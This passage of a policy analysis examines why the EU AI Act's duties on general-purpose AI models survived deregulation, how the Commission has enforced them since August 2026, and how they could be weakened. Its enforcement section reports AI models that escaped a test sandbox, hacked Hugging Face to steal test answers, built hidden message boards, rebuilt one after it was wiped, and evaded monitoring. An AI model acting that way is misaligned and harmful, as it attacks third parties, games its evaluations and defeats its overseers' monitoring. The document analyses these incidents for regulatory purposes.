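Whether companies had compliance tools only partly explains why the laws fared differently. The lack of tools helps explain the delays to the deforestation regulation and the high-risk rules. But lawmakers released most companies from sustainability reporting even though a full set of standards existed. Standards can add to the burden if they require a company to collect a lot of data. The Code of Practice may have protected Article 55 from a delay without protecting it from cuts.

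The number and size of the companies affected fit the outcomes better. Lawmakers cut rules that applied to tens of thousands of businesses and kept rules that applied to about a dozen. They also exempted smaller companies from the sustainability directives while keeping the largest in scope. This comparison is useful because the subject, timing and political mood were the same for all companies under a given directive. Article 55 already had a narrow scope, which the other laws got only after lawmakers cut them. Rules for large companies could still be delayed, as the deforestation rules were for Nestlé and everyone else.

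The Commission also had little to gain from cutting the model duties. It aimed to reduce reporting burdens by at least 25% for all companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones. If 15 developers each spent €10 million a year on the systemic-risk duties, the invented figure used earlier, abolishing those duties would have saved at most €150 million a year. That is about a thirtieth of what the Commission expected to save through its changes to sustainability reporting, and small companies would have received hardly any of it.

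Opposition within Europe fits the outcomes about as well. Agriculture ministers had to answer to farmers and foresters at home, while few governments had a domestic developer that Article 55 would bind. Both findings support the explanation that the duties on general-purpose AI models survived because they fell on few companies, most of them foreign. The cases are better evidence that the number of companies mattered than that their nationality did, because the sustainability and deforestation laws bind European and foreign companies alike.

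The effect of foreign equivalents is harder to judge, because the cases include no rule with strong ones. None of the laws that lawmakers cut had a close counterpart abroad that would have kept most companies doing the same work, so the cuts are consistent with the version of lock-in based on overlap. But the foreign laws closest to Article 55 were not yet in force in November 2025 either.

The idea that the EU kept the model duties to avoid giving in to Washington fits these cases poorly. The United States opposed the deforestation regulation, and EU lawmakers delayed it twice. The Commission announced the end of the liability proposal just after JD Vance's speech in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that the American position may have influenced the decision, but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor. American pressure did not visibly make the EU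 more determined in either case.

With only four cases, the comparison can't show which of several causes that occur together mattered most. A law that applies to many companies also tends to apply to small ones, affect every Member State and give many governments a reason to object. The laws also differ in subject and legal form, and one was never adopted. The cases aren't independent either, because Poland used the delay to the sustainability rules as a model when it suggested pausing parts of the AI Act.

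The choice of cases probably makes the pattern look clearer than it is. The three comparison laws are of interest here because lawmakers had already cut, delayed or dropped them. The comparison leaves out EU laws that bind many companies and came through the same years unchanged, and enough of those would weaken the conclusion about the number of companies. The most useful addition would be a law that binds only a few large European companies backed by their governments, because it would show whether binding few companies is enough to protect a rule when those companies are not foreign.

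## Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026. By early December it had questioned more than 30 companies and asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents, but it had not announced any formal proceedings, model evaluations or fines.

### What the Commission can do

Before 2 August, the AI Office could only ask model providers to cooperate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that its new powers are meant to escalate. The Office can start by demanding documents and information. If the answers leave doubts, it can evaluate the model and demand the access it needs to do so. It can then require the provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

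The ceiling for fines is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The €15 million ceiling applies to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. A developer with €200 million in turnover could be fined up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover.

The Commission can fine a company before reaching the end of the sequence if the company refuses an information request or gives an incomplete or misleading answer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

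| Power | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information (Article 91) | More than 30 companies in August; OpenAI and Anthropic again in the autumn |
| Evaluate a model and demand access to it (Article 92) | None |
| Require corrective measures, or restrict or withdraw a model (Article 93) | None |
| Fine the provider (Article 101) | None |

In the spring and early summer of 2026, before the second of these powers began, the Commission depended on each company's goodwill for access to the newest models. OpenAI granted it access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to let EU institutions use Mythos, its model with strong cyberattack capabilities. IAPP reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed" once the powers began. The Commission has not announced that it has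 compelled access to any model since then.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the incident. OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to a sandbox, a closed computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

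OpenAI staff gave more detail at a security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August. Copies of the models had turned an internal system for distributing software into a message board, where they shared working attacks. OpenAI wiped the board and closed the flaws that had made it possible, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. Küsters reports in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the company's monitoring had missed all this, and that the first useful clue came from an outage caused by heavy model traffic. The monitoring failure also matters to the EU because incident reporting under the AI Act depends on the provider noticing the incident.

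The break-in had no influence on the decision to keep the systemic-risk duties. Negotiators had agreed on the AI Omnibus in May, and the presidents of Parliament and the Council had signed it eight days before Hugging Face's announcement. The incident may make the duties harder to remove in future, though.

### What OpenAI had to report

The break-in injured nobody and apparently did limited financial damage, so it may not have met the Act's definition of a serious incident. But OpenAI had signed the Code, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI first learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's announcement, its deadline was 21 July, the day the company went public about it.

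Experts disagree about whether the reporting duty applied. Küsters, of the think tank CEP, argues that the incident probably fell outside it, because the Act exempts research before release and because he reads the duty as covering only models already on sale. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, replies in effect that GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties for at least one of the two models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also considers the incident reportable, but warns that future ones may not be.

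The objection about GPT-5.6 Sol is a good one, but it would not help if a developer tested only unreleased models. OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was mainly responsible. The Commission's guidelines offer a broader reason to apply Article 55, because under them a provider's duties begin when the main training run starts. No court has ruled on the guidelines.

OpenAI did notify the AI Office, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms. The company may have believed it had to, or it may have volunteered the information because it was about to tell the public anyway.

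According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Benifei had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. His complaint is consistent with OpenAI's notification if the notification reached the AI Office after the post. Either way, almost everything the EU knew at that stage came from the two companies involved.

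The incident also illustrates what Article 55 adds to American state law. Arnold and Llerena examine the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois, which share one definition of a critical safety incident. Without serious harm, the break-in could count as one only under the rule on models that deceive their developer, and Arnold and Llerena find it far from clear that the break-in qualifies.

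So even in California, whose law was already in force, OpenAI may have had no duty to report the most serious incident of the summer. This slightly weakens the lock-in explanation, because the EU's incident-reporting duty seems to overlap less with foreign law than a comparison of the deadlines suggests. This objection would be stronger if OpenAI had not also disclosed the break-in publicly.

### Incidents that outsiders found

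OpenAI's other two incidents were a harder test because outsiders discovered them. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages on it for two months, producing about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, after researchers had found the posts. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attacks.

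A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, although the AI Office was in contact with the company about it. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which relies on Reuters, says Regnier confirmed that a report had arrived but declined to say when. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the incident. If Reuters is right, OpenAI reported only one of the two incidents, and did so months after it happened.

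Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That reading is defensible because nobody has shown that the agents in the wiki case stole anything or caused measurable harm. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a clear deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without doing damage, and legislators left this gap when they kept Article 55 unchanged.

The Commission has tried to make reporting more useful without changing the law. It published a template in November 2025 and assured companies that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. In September, Regnier warned that reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to describe precisely how the company would address the problem.

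### From the first requests to a possible investigation

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had reached the internet during tests and hacked three outside organisations.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The list of Code signatories had 22 names in September, counting xAI, so the AI Office also sent requests to at least nine companies that were not on it.

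Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests but did not name the companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. He thinks the requests show that the AI Office expected companies to have spent the past year working out whether their models carried systemic risk, drafting their documentation, and either signing the Code or finding another way to comply.

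The Commission began enforcing the copyright duties and the systemic-risk duties at the same time.

In early October the Commission turned to individual cases and asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the attacks by their models, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX dated 9 October. The companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article. Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Borak had also mentioned a hacking incident involving a Meta model, but the case-specific requests that became public went only to OpenAI and Anthropic.

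The Commission asked both companies for more information in November. According to Uuk's summary of a report by Rapporteur, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming technically harder to monitor. This question goes beyond the summer's incidents because many of the safeguards in developers' frameworks rely on monitoring.

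On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission would say only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption for research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers had questioned in October whether the Act applies to internal research. A formal case would probably force the Commission to defend its reading of the exemption, and the companies could take the dispute to court.

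### Staff and sources of information

The unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people when the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If all of them had worked on the August replies, each would have handled roughly one company and had no time to test a model.

Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the AI Office with a new enforcement team, but it is unclear how many people have joined since. New staff may not work on general-purpose AI models, because the AI Omnibus also gave the AI Office more AI systems to supervise. The Commission estimated in its proposal that these new tasks would require 53 posts.

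Outside experts provide some help. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists held its first meeting in the summer, and the AI Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). His work includes model testing and evaluation.

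The AI Office was still ahead of most national authorities. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight Member States had told the Commission their single contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline had passed in August 2025. Central enforcement was one reason the Commission could begin work on models on time while the high-risk rules were delayed.

To learn about problems that companies don't report, the AI Office has set up three channels:

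- Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of model providers can use a whistleblower tool, which the Commission launched in November 2025, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It is the only one of the three that allows anonymous reports, as PPC Land points out.
- Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model can complain that its provider has breached Articles 53 to 55. They must give their names and explain their case, under the rules in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).
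- Anyone can complain about the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but this tool does not cover the duties on models.

A company attacked by an escaped model, such as Hugging Face, can complain through the channel for model duties if it builds a system on that model. Otherwise it seems to have no formal way to complain about a breach of Article 55, although it can write to the AI Office or go to the press.

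Whistleblowers may be more useful. Outsiders found the wiki and RubyGems incidents months after they happened, whereas some of OpenAI's staff knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything. The AI Office treats whistleblower reports as confidential, so nobody outside it knows whether it has received any.

### How hard to push

In November, three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders in an open letter for full enforcement. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They wanted the Commission not only to ask questions but also to use its other powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary, they also wanted the EU to be able to verify the computing power and test results that providers declare, because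 the most demanding duties currently depend on companies' own statements.

The second demand seems more urgent. The AI Office could threaten a fine immediately, but with 36 people it would struggle to show that a developer's evaluation was poor. A company's safety framework and model report can look complete even if the tests behind them were weak.

Mätzler describes the Commission's supervision before August as "very cooperative", and since then it has used only the mildest of its powers. There are reasonable arguments for this restraint. Article 55 is short and open-ended, and the Commission was still explaining parts of the Code to signatories at the end of October. The Commission also depends on developers to disclose incidents that it has little chance of discovering otherwise. If OpenAI becomes the subject of the first investigation under the Act after reporting the Hugging Face break-in,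 another developer might report less.

But voluntary cooperation had already fallen short by October, when the AI Office found the companies' documents insufficient. Lawfare argues that the AI Office's choices in its first months will determine whether providers take the Code seriously or treat it as a voluntary gesture. Four months is not long for a regulator to spend gathering information, and the requests became more specific each time, but another year of questions with no evaluation would be harder to defend.

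Stricter enforcement would also give developers more to gain from repeal. Under the cost model used earlier, repeal saves little if companies would do the same work anyway. But without the EU duties, they would no longer have to answer the AI Office's questions, give its staff access to models or defend a formal case. Developers that stayed quiet while the Commission could not enforce Article 55 may therefore become less tolerant of it, and their reaction to a first investigation would be better evidence of whether they accept it than their silence during the negotiations.

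## How the duties could be loosened from here

Repealing Article 55 would take a new law, but the Commission could weaken the systemic-risk duties in several ways without one. The table lists the routes roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Route | Who decides | Main limit | Used so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guidelines | Commission | Wording of the Act; Court of Justice | Yes, to narrow the general-purpose category in 2025 |
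| Exempting a single model | Commission | Model must trail the most advanced ones | No known case |
| Weaker Code or standards | Drafters, then Commission | Article 55 itself | No |
| Higher compute threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Must reflect the state of the art | No, but under review |
| New legislation | Commission proposes; Parliament and Council adopt | Full legislative procedure | Yes, for other duties |

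### Guidelines on who is covered

The European Commission can amend or withdraw its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models without a vote in Parliament or the Council. It opened a consultation on them on 22 April 2025, showed Member States a draft on 30 June and published them on 18 July. The process took less than three months, compared with almost eight for the AI Omnibus.

The Commission can narrow the category of general-purpose models without legislation, and it did so while writing the first version of its guidelines. It raised the compute threshold tenfold, from 10^22 operations in the draft to 10^23 in the final text, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two. The Commission explained that its smaller example models came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not consider typical of what the Act should cover. The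 Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had found at least 201 models above the new threshold and 126 more that might exceed it. The change affected the duties in Article 53 but not those in Article 55, because models this small are far below the systemic-risk threshold.

The guidelines also say that, as a rough test, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. The Commission acknowledges that few adaptations currently reach this level. In June 2025, DIGITALEUROPE had asked lawmakers to spare most companies that adapt models, and six weeks later the guidelines gave it much of what it wanted. However, the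 test is a poor guide to danger, because a company can train a model to ignore its safeguards with far less compute.

The guidelines also set out which computation counts towards the 10^25 threshold. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^24 operations to train a model and 4 × 10^24 to generate private training data for it. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the Act presumes systemic risk. If the Commission stopped counting the computation used to generate data, the model would fall below the threshold. The Commission would have trouble justifying that change, because recital 111 of the Act expressly includes synthetic data generation. It has more freedom on points the recital doesn't address. For example, if a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, the guidelines leave out the computation used for the large one.

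A revision could also reduce the duties of companies that remain covered. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not list cyberattacks, but under the guidelines the AI Office expects providers to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases in which a model copies itself out of the company's control. Signatories of the Code have separately promised to report such breaches. If the Commission deleted one sentence from the guidelines, Meta and other companies that haven't signed the Code would no longer be expected to report them.

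### The case of ESM3

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine a family of models that the guidelines appear to leave out. ESM3 designs proteins. Given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, it fills in the rest. Qureshi and colleagues think it could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They call this a subjective judgement, and cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the danger.

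The Act could be read to cover ESM3. It does not define "significant generality", and recital 98 refers to models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating a model as posing a systemic risk, also mentions biological sequences. But the test in the guidelines is whether a model can generate language, or images or video from text, and they give models of "physical systems" as an example of what is out of scope. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 falls outside the duties on both general-purpose and systemic-risk models.

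The exclusion is less firm than they suggest, because the guidelines allow for exceptional models that fail the usual test but are still general-purpose. Their compute figure also looks wrong. They report 1.07 × 10^24 operations and 771 billion tokens of training data for the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, but the usual rule of thumb gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations for one pass through that much data. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, with 98 billion parameters. Only the smallest version is publicly downloadable, and it may fail the compute test as well as the language test.

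The Commission could carry out two of the four proposed remedies alone: designating ESM3 as a systemic-risk model and rewriting the guidelines. The other two are amending the Act and using other EU laws, such as export controls. ESM3 was never clearly covered, so leaving it out did not loosen anything. But the Commission could use the same discretion to exclude models that are covered now. For example, the guidelines currently treat computer code as text, but a new version could class a model that mainly writes code as too narrow to be general-purpose, even if it was very good at cyberattacks.

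The Commission can also release individual models from the systemic-risk duties. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the duties end as soon as it informs the provider. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a standard that changes over time, so a model at the frontier in 2025 could later qualify for release without any change to the model or the rules. A lenient Commission could release many models this way.

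The Court of Justice could overrule the Commission's reading, but only once a case reaches it. A company has an obvious reason to sue if the Commission reads its duties too broadly, but it is less clear who would sue, or be allowed to, if the Commission reads them too narrowly.

### A weaker Code, or weaker frameworks

The AI Office must review the Code of Practice at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. If a new version dropped harmful manipulation from the mandatory risks, the Commission would have to explain in its published adequacy assessment why the Code still covered the duties in Article 55. That would be fairly easy, because Article 55 does not name manipulation or any other specific risk. Removing model evaluation altogether would be much harder to defend, because Article 55 expressly requires it.

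Companies could also weaken their own safety frameworks without any change to the Code. The Commission's published assessment covers the Code but not what each signatory does under it. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and need not always publish them. If a developer raised the level of risk it accepts, outsiders might not find out unless the change appeared in a public summary or in a framework it publishes under American state law.

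The Code's main protection against this is that signatories must keep up with the state of the art. That works well if one company falls behind the others, but badly if several leading developers relax their frameworks together, because their practice is a large part of the AI Office's basis for comparison. The drafters of the first Code drew on industry practice, and the drafters of a second might do the same after that practice had weakened. The AI Office could still object that a framework no longer meets Article 55, but it would have to rely on its own experts' view of good testing.

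The European Commission also describes the Code as a temporary tool, for use until harmonised standards are ready. The AI Office would have to presume that a company following a harmonised standard complied, whereas following the Code gives no such presumption of conformity. A weak standard would therefore do more damage than a weak Code. If the standards are late or unsatisfactory, the Commission can write common specifications instead. Standards bodies have been slow even with the high-risk rules, so standards are unlikely to weaken the duties soon.

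### Moving the threshold to 10^26

To raise the compute threshold, the Commission must adopt a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament objects by a majority of all its members or the Council objects by a qualified majority. Opponents would therefore need a majority to block a higher threshold, whereas in ordinary legislation its supporters would need one to pass it.

The Act allows the Commission to change the 10^25 threshold so that it continues to reflect the state of the art. The guidelines mention better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for updating it. As developers use more compute for their best models, the threshold covers more models that are no longer at the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. But better algorithms are also a reason to lower it, because they let a developer reach a dangerous level of capability with less compute.

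Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 operations would match California's threshold and free most of the models now above the line from the systemic-risk duties. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations, and probably only a few of those exceeded 10^26, so the change would have freed about 25 or more. One of them is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta released the model before August 2025, so the company has until August 2027 to comply. If the Commission raised the threshold before then, Meta might never have to meet the systemic-risk duties for that model.

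The current number is harder to estimate, because many developers do not publish their training compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's December 2026 post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had needed less than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to the same post, public estimates of their compute had tended to be too high. An error by a factor of two can change the count. A model that outsiders put at 1.5 × 10^26 operations would fall below the new threshold if the true figure was 7.5 × 10^25.

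Some models below the new threshold would still fall under Article 55, because the Act also covers any model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced ones. But their developers would probably no longer have to notify the Commission, because the compute thresholds are currently the only triggers for notification under the guidelines. The AI Office would have to notice each model, gather evidence about its capabilities and argue to the developer that it qualifies. With its small staff, the office might do this for only a few famous models.

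### A second round of legislation

The European Commission has not proposed any amendment to the model duties, but it has started a wider review of the combined effect of EU digital laws. It announced this "comprehensive digital fitness check" with the digital simplification package of November 2025. The review cannot change any law by itself, but the Commission could use its findings to justify a new proposal.

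Meta (2026) asked for such a proposal in a 44-page paper dated 11 March, its reply to the consultation on the fitness check. This appears to be the long paper that it sent to the German digital ministry later that month. In the accompanying two-page paper, Meta asked only for a pause of the model duties. In the long one, it also urged the EU to "reconsider" the chapter on general-purpose models and let existing law govern the underlying technology, so it had not given up its aim of removing the chapter.

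Meta argued that the chapter overlaps with data protection and copyright law and relies on compute thresholds that will soon be out of date. The overlap argument mainly supports cutting the copyright and training-data duties in Article 53, since neither data protection nor copyright law requires tests for dangerous capabilities. The Commission could address the concern about thresholds by updating the threshold, without a new law.

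A less conspicuous request from Meta might do more harm to Article 55. Meta wants every digital regulator to be required to promote innovation and to assess the economic impact of each finding that a company has broken the rules. If lawmakers applied this to the AI Office, the office would have to do more work before acting against a developer, even though the text of Article 55 would stay the same.

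The AI Act also has a review clause, Article 112. In the 2024 text, it requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028 and report on the whole Act by August 2029. The clause mentions general-purpose models specifically in connection with standards for their energy use. It sets no date for reconsidering Article 55, but the Commission can propose amendments whenever it thinks they are necessary. Reviews can also lead to stricter rules. In the amending law, EU legislators cited the part of Article 112 on banned practices when explaining the two new bans.

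Other calls for further changes in 2026 were less specific about models. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the simplification drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. Raposo's criticism of the AI Omnibus concerned high-risk systems. If a second law amended the rules on those systems, Parliament and the Council could still add changes to the model duties that the Commission had not proposed, which could put Article 55 at risk. They could equally make the duties stricter, and the incidents of summer 2026 have given them reasons to do so.

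### Which routes lock-in would block

Lock-in is most effective against repeal. In the earlier example with 70% overlap, a €2 million lobbying campaign cost more than the developer could expect to gain from it.

Lobbying for new guidelines is much cheaper. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a narrower reading of the duties would save the same developer €1 million a year, and that a €100,000 submission to a consultation makes that reading ten percentage points more likely. Over five years the expected gain is 0.1 × 5 × €1 million, or €500,000, five times the cost. A company that would not bother to fight Article 55 might therefore still lobby hard over the definition of a serious incident.

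Foreign laws may make it easier to raise the threshold. The Commission could present a move to 10^26 as matching California and New York, whose laws cover only models above that figure. Developers of models between the current threshold and 10^26 would also save the most, because no American state law would require them to keep doing the work. The main resistance from industry would probably come from companies with larger models, which would keep their duties while rivals with smaller models lost theirs.

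Companies' existing practices do more to protect the duties when the AI Office revises the Code, because companies have little reason to push for removing tests they would run anyway. They have more reason to oppose the parts that went beyond their earlier practice, such as the manipulation tests and the internal audit function, and the AI Office could drop those without changing the rest. A change to the Code would be public, but if the AI Office accepted a weaker framework from one developer, a competitor that had kept its own framework strict might never learn of it.
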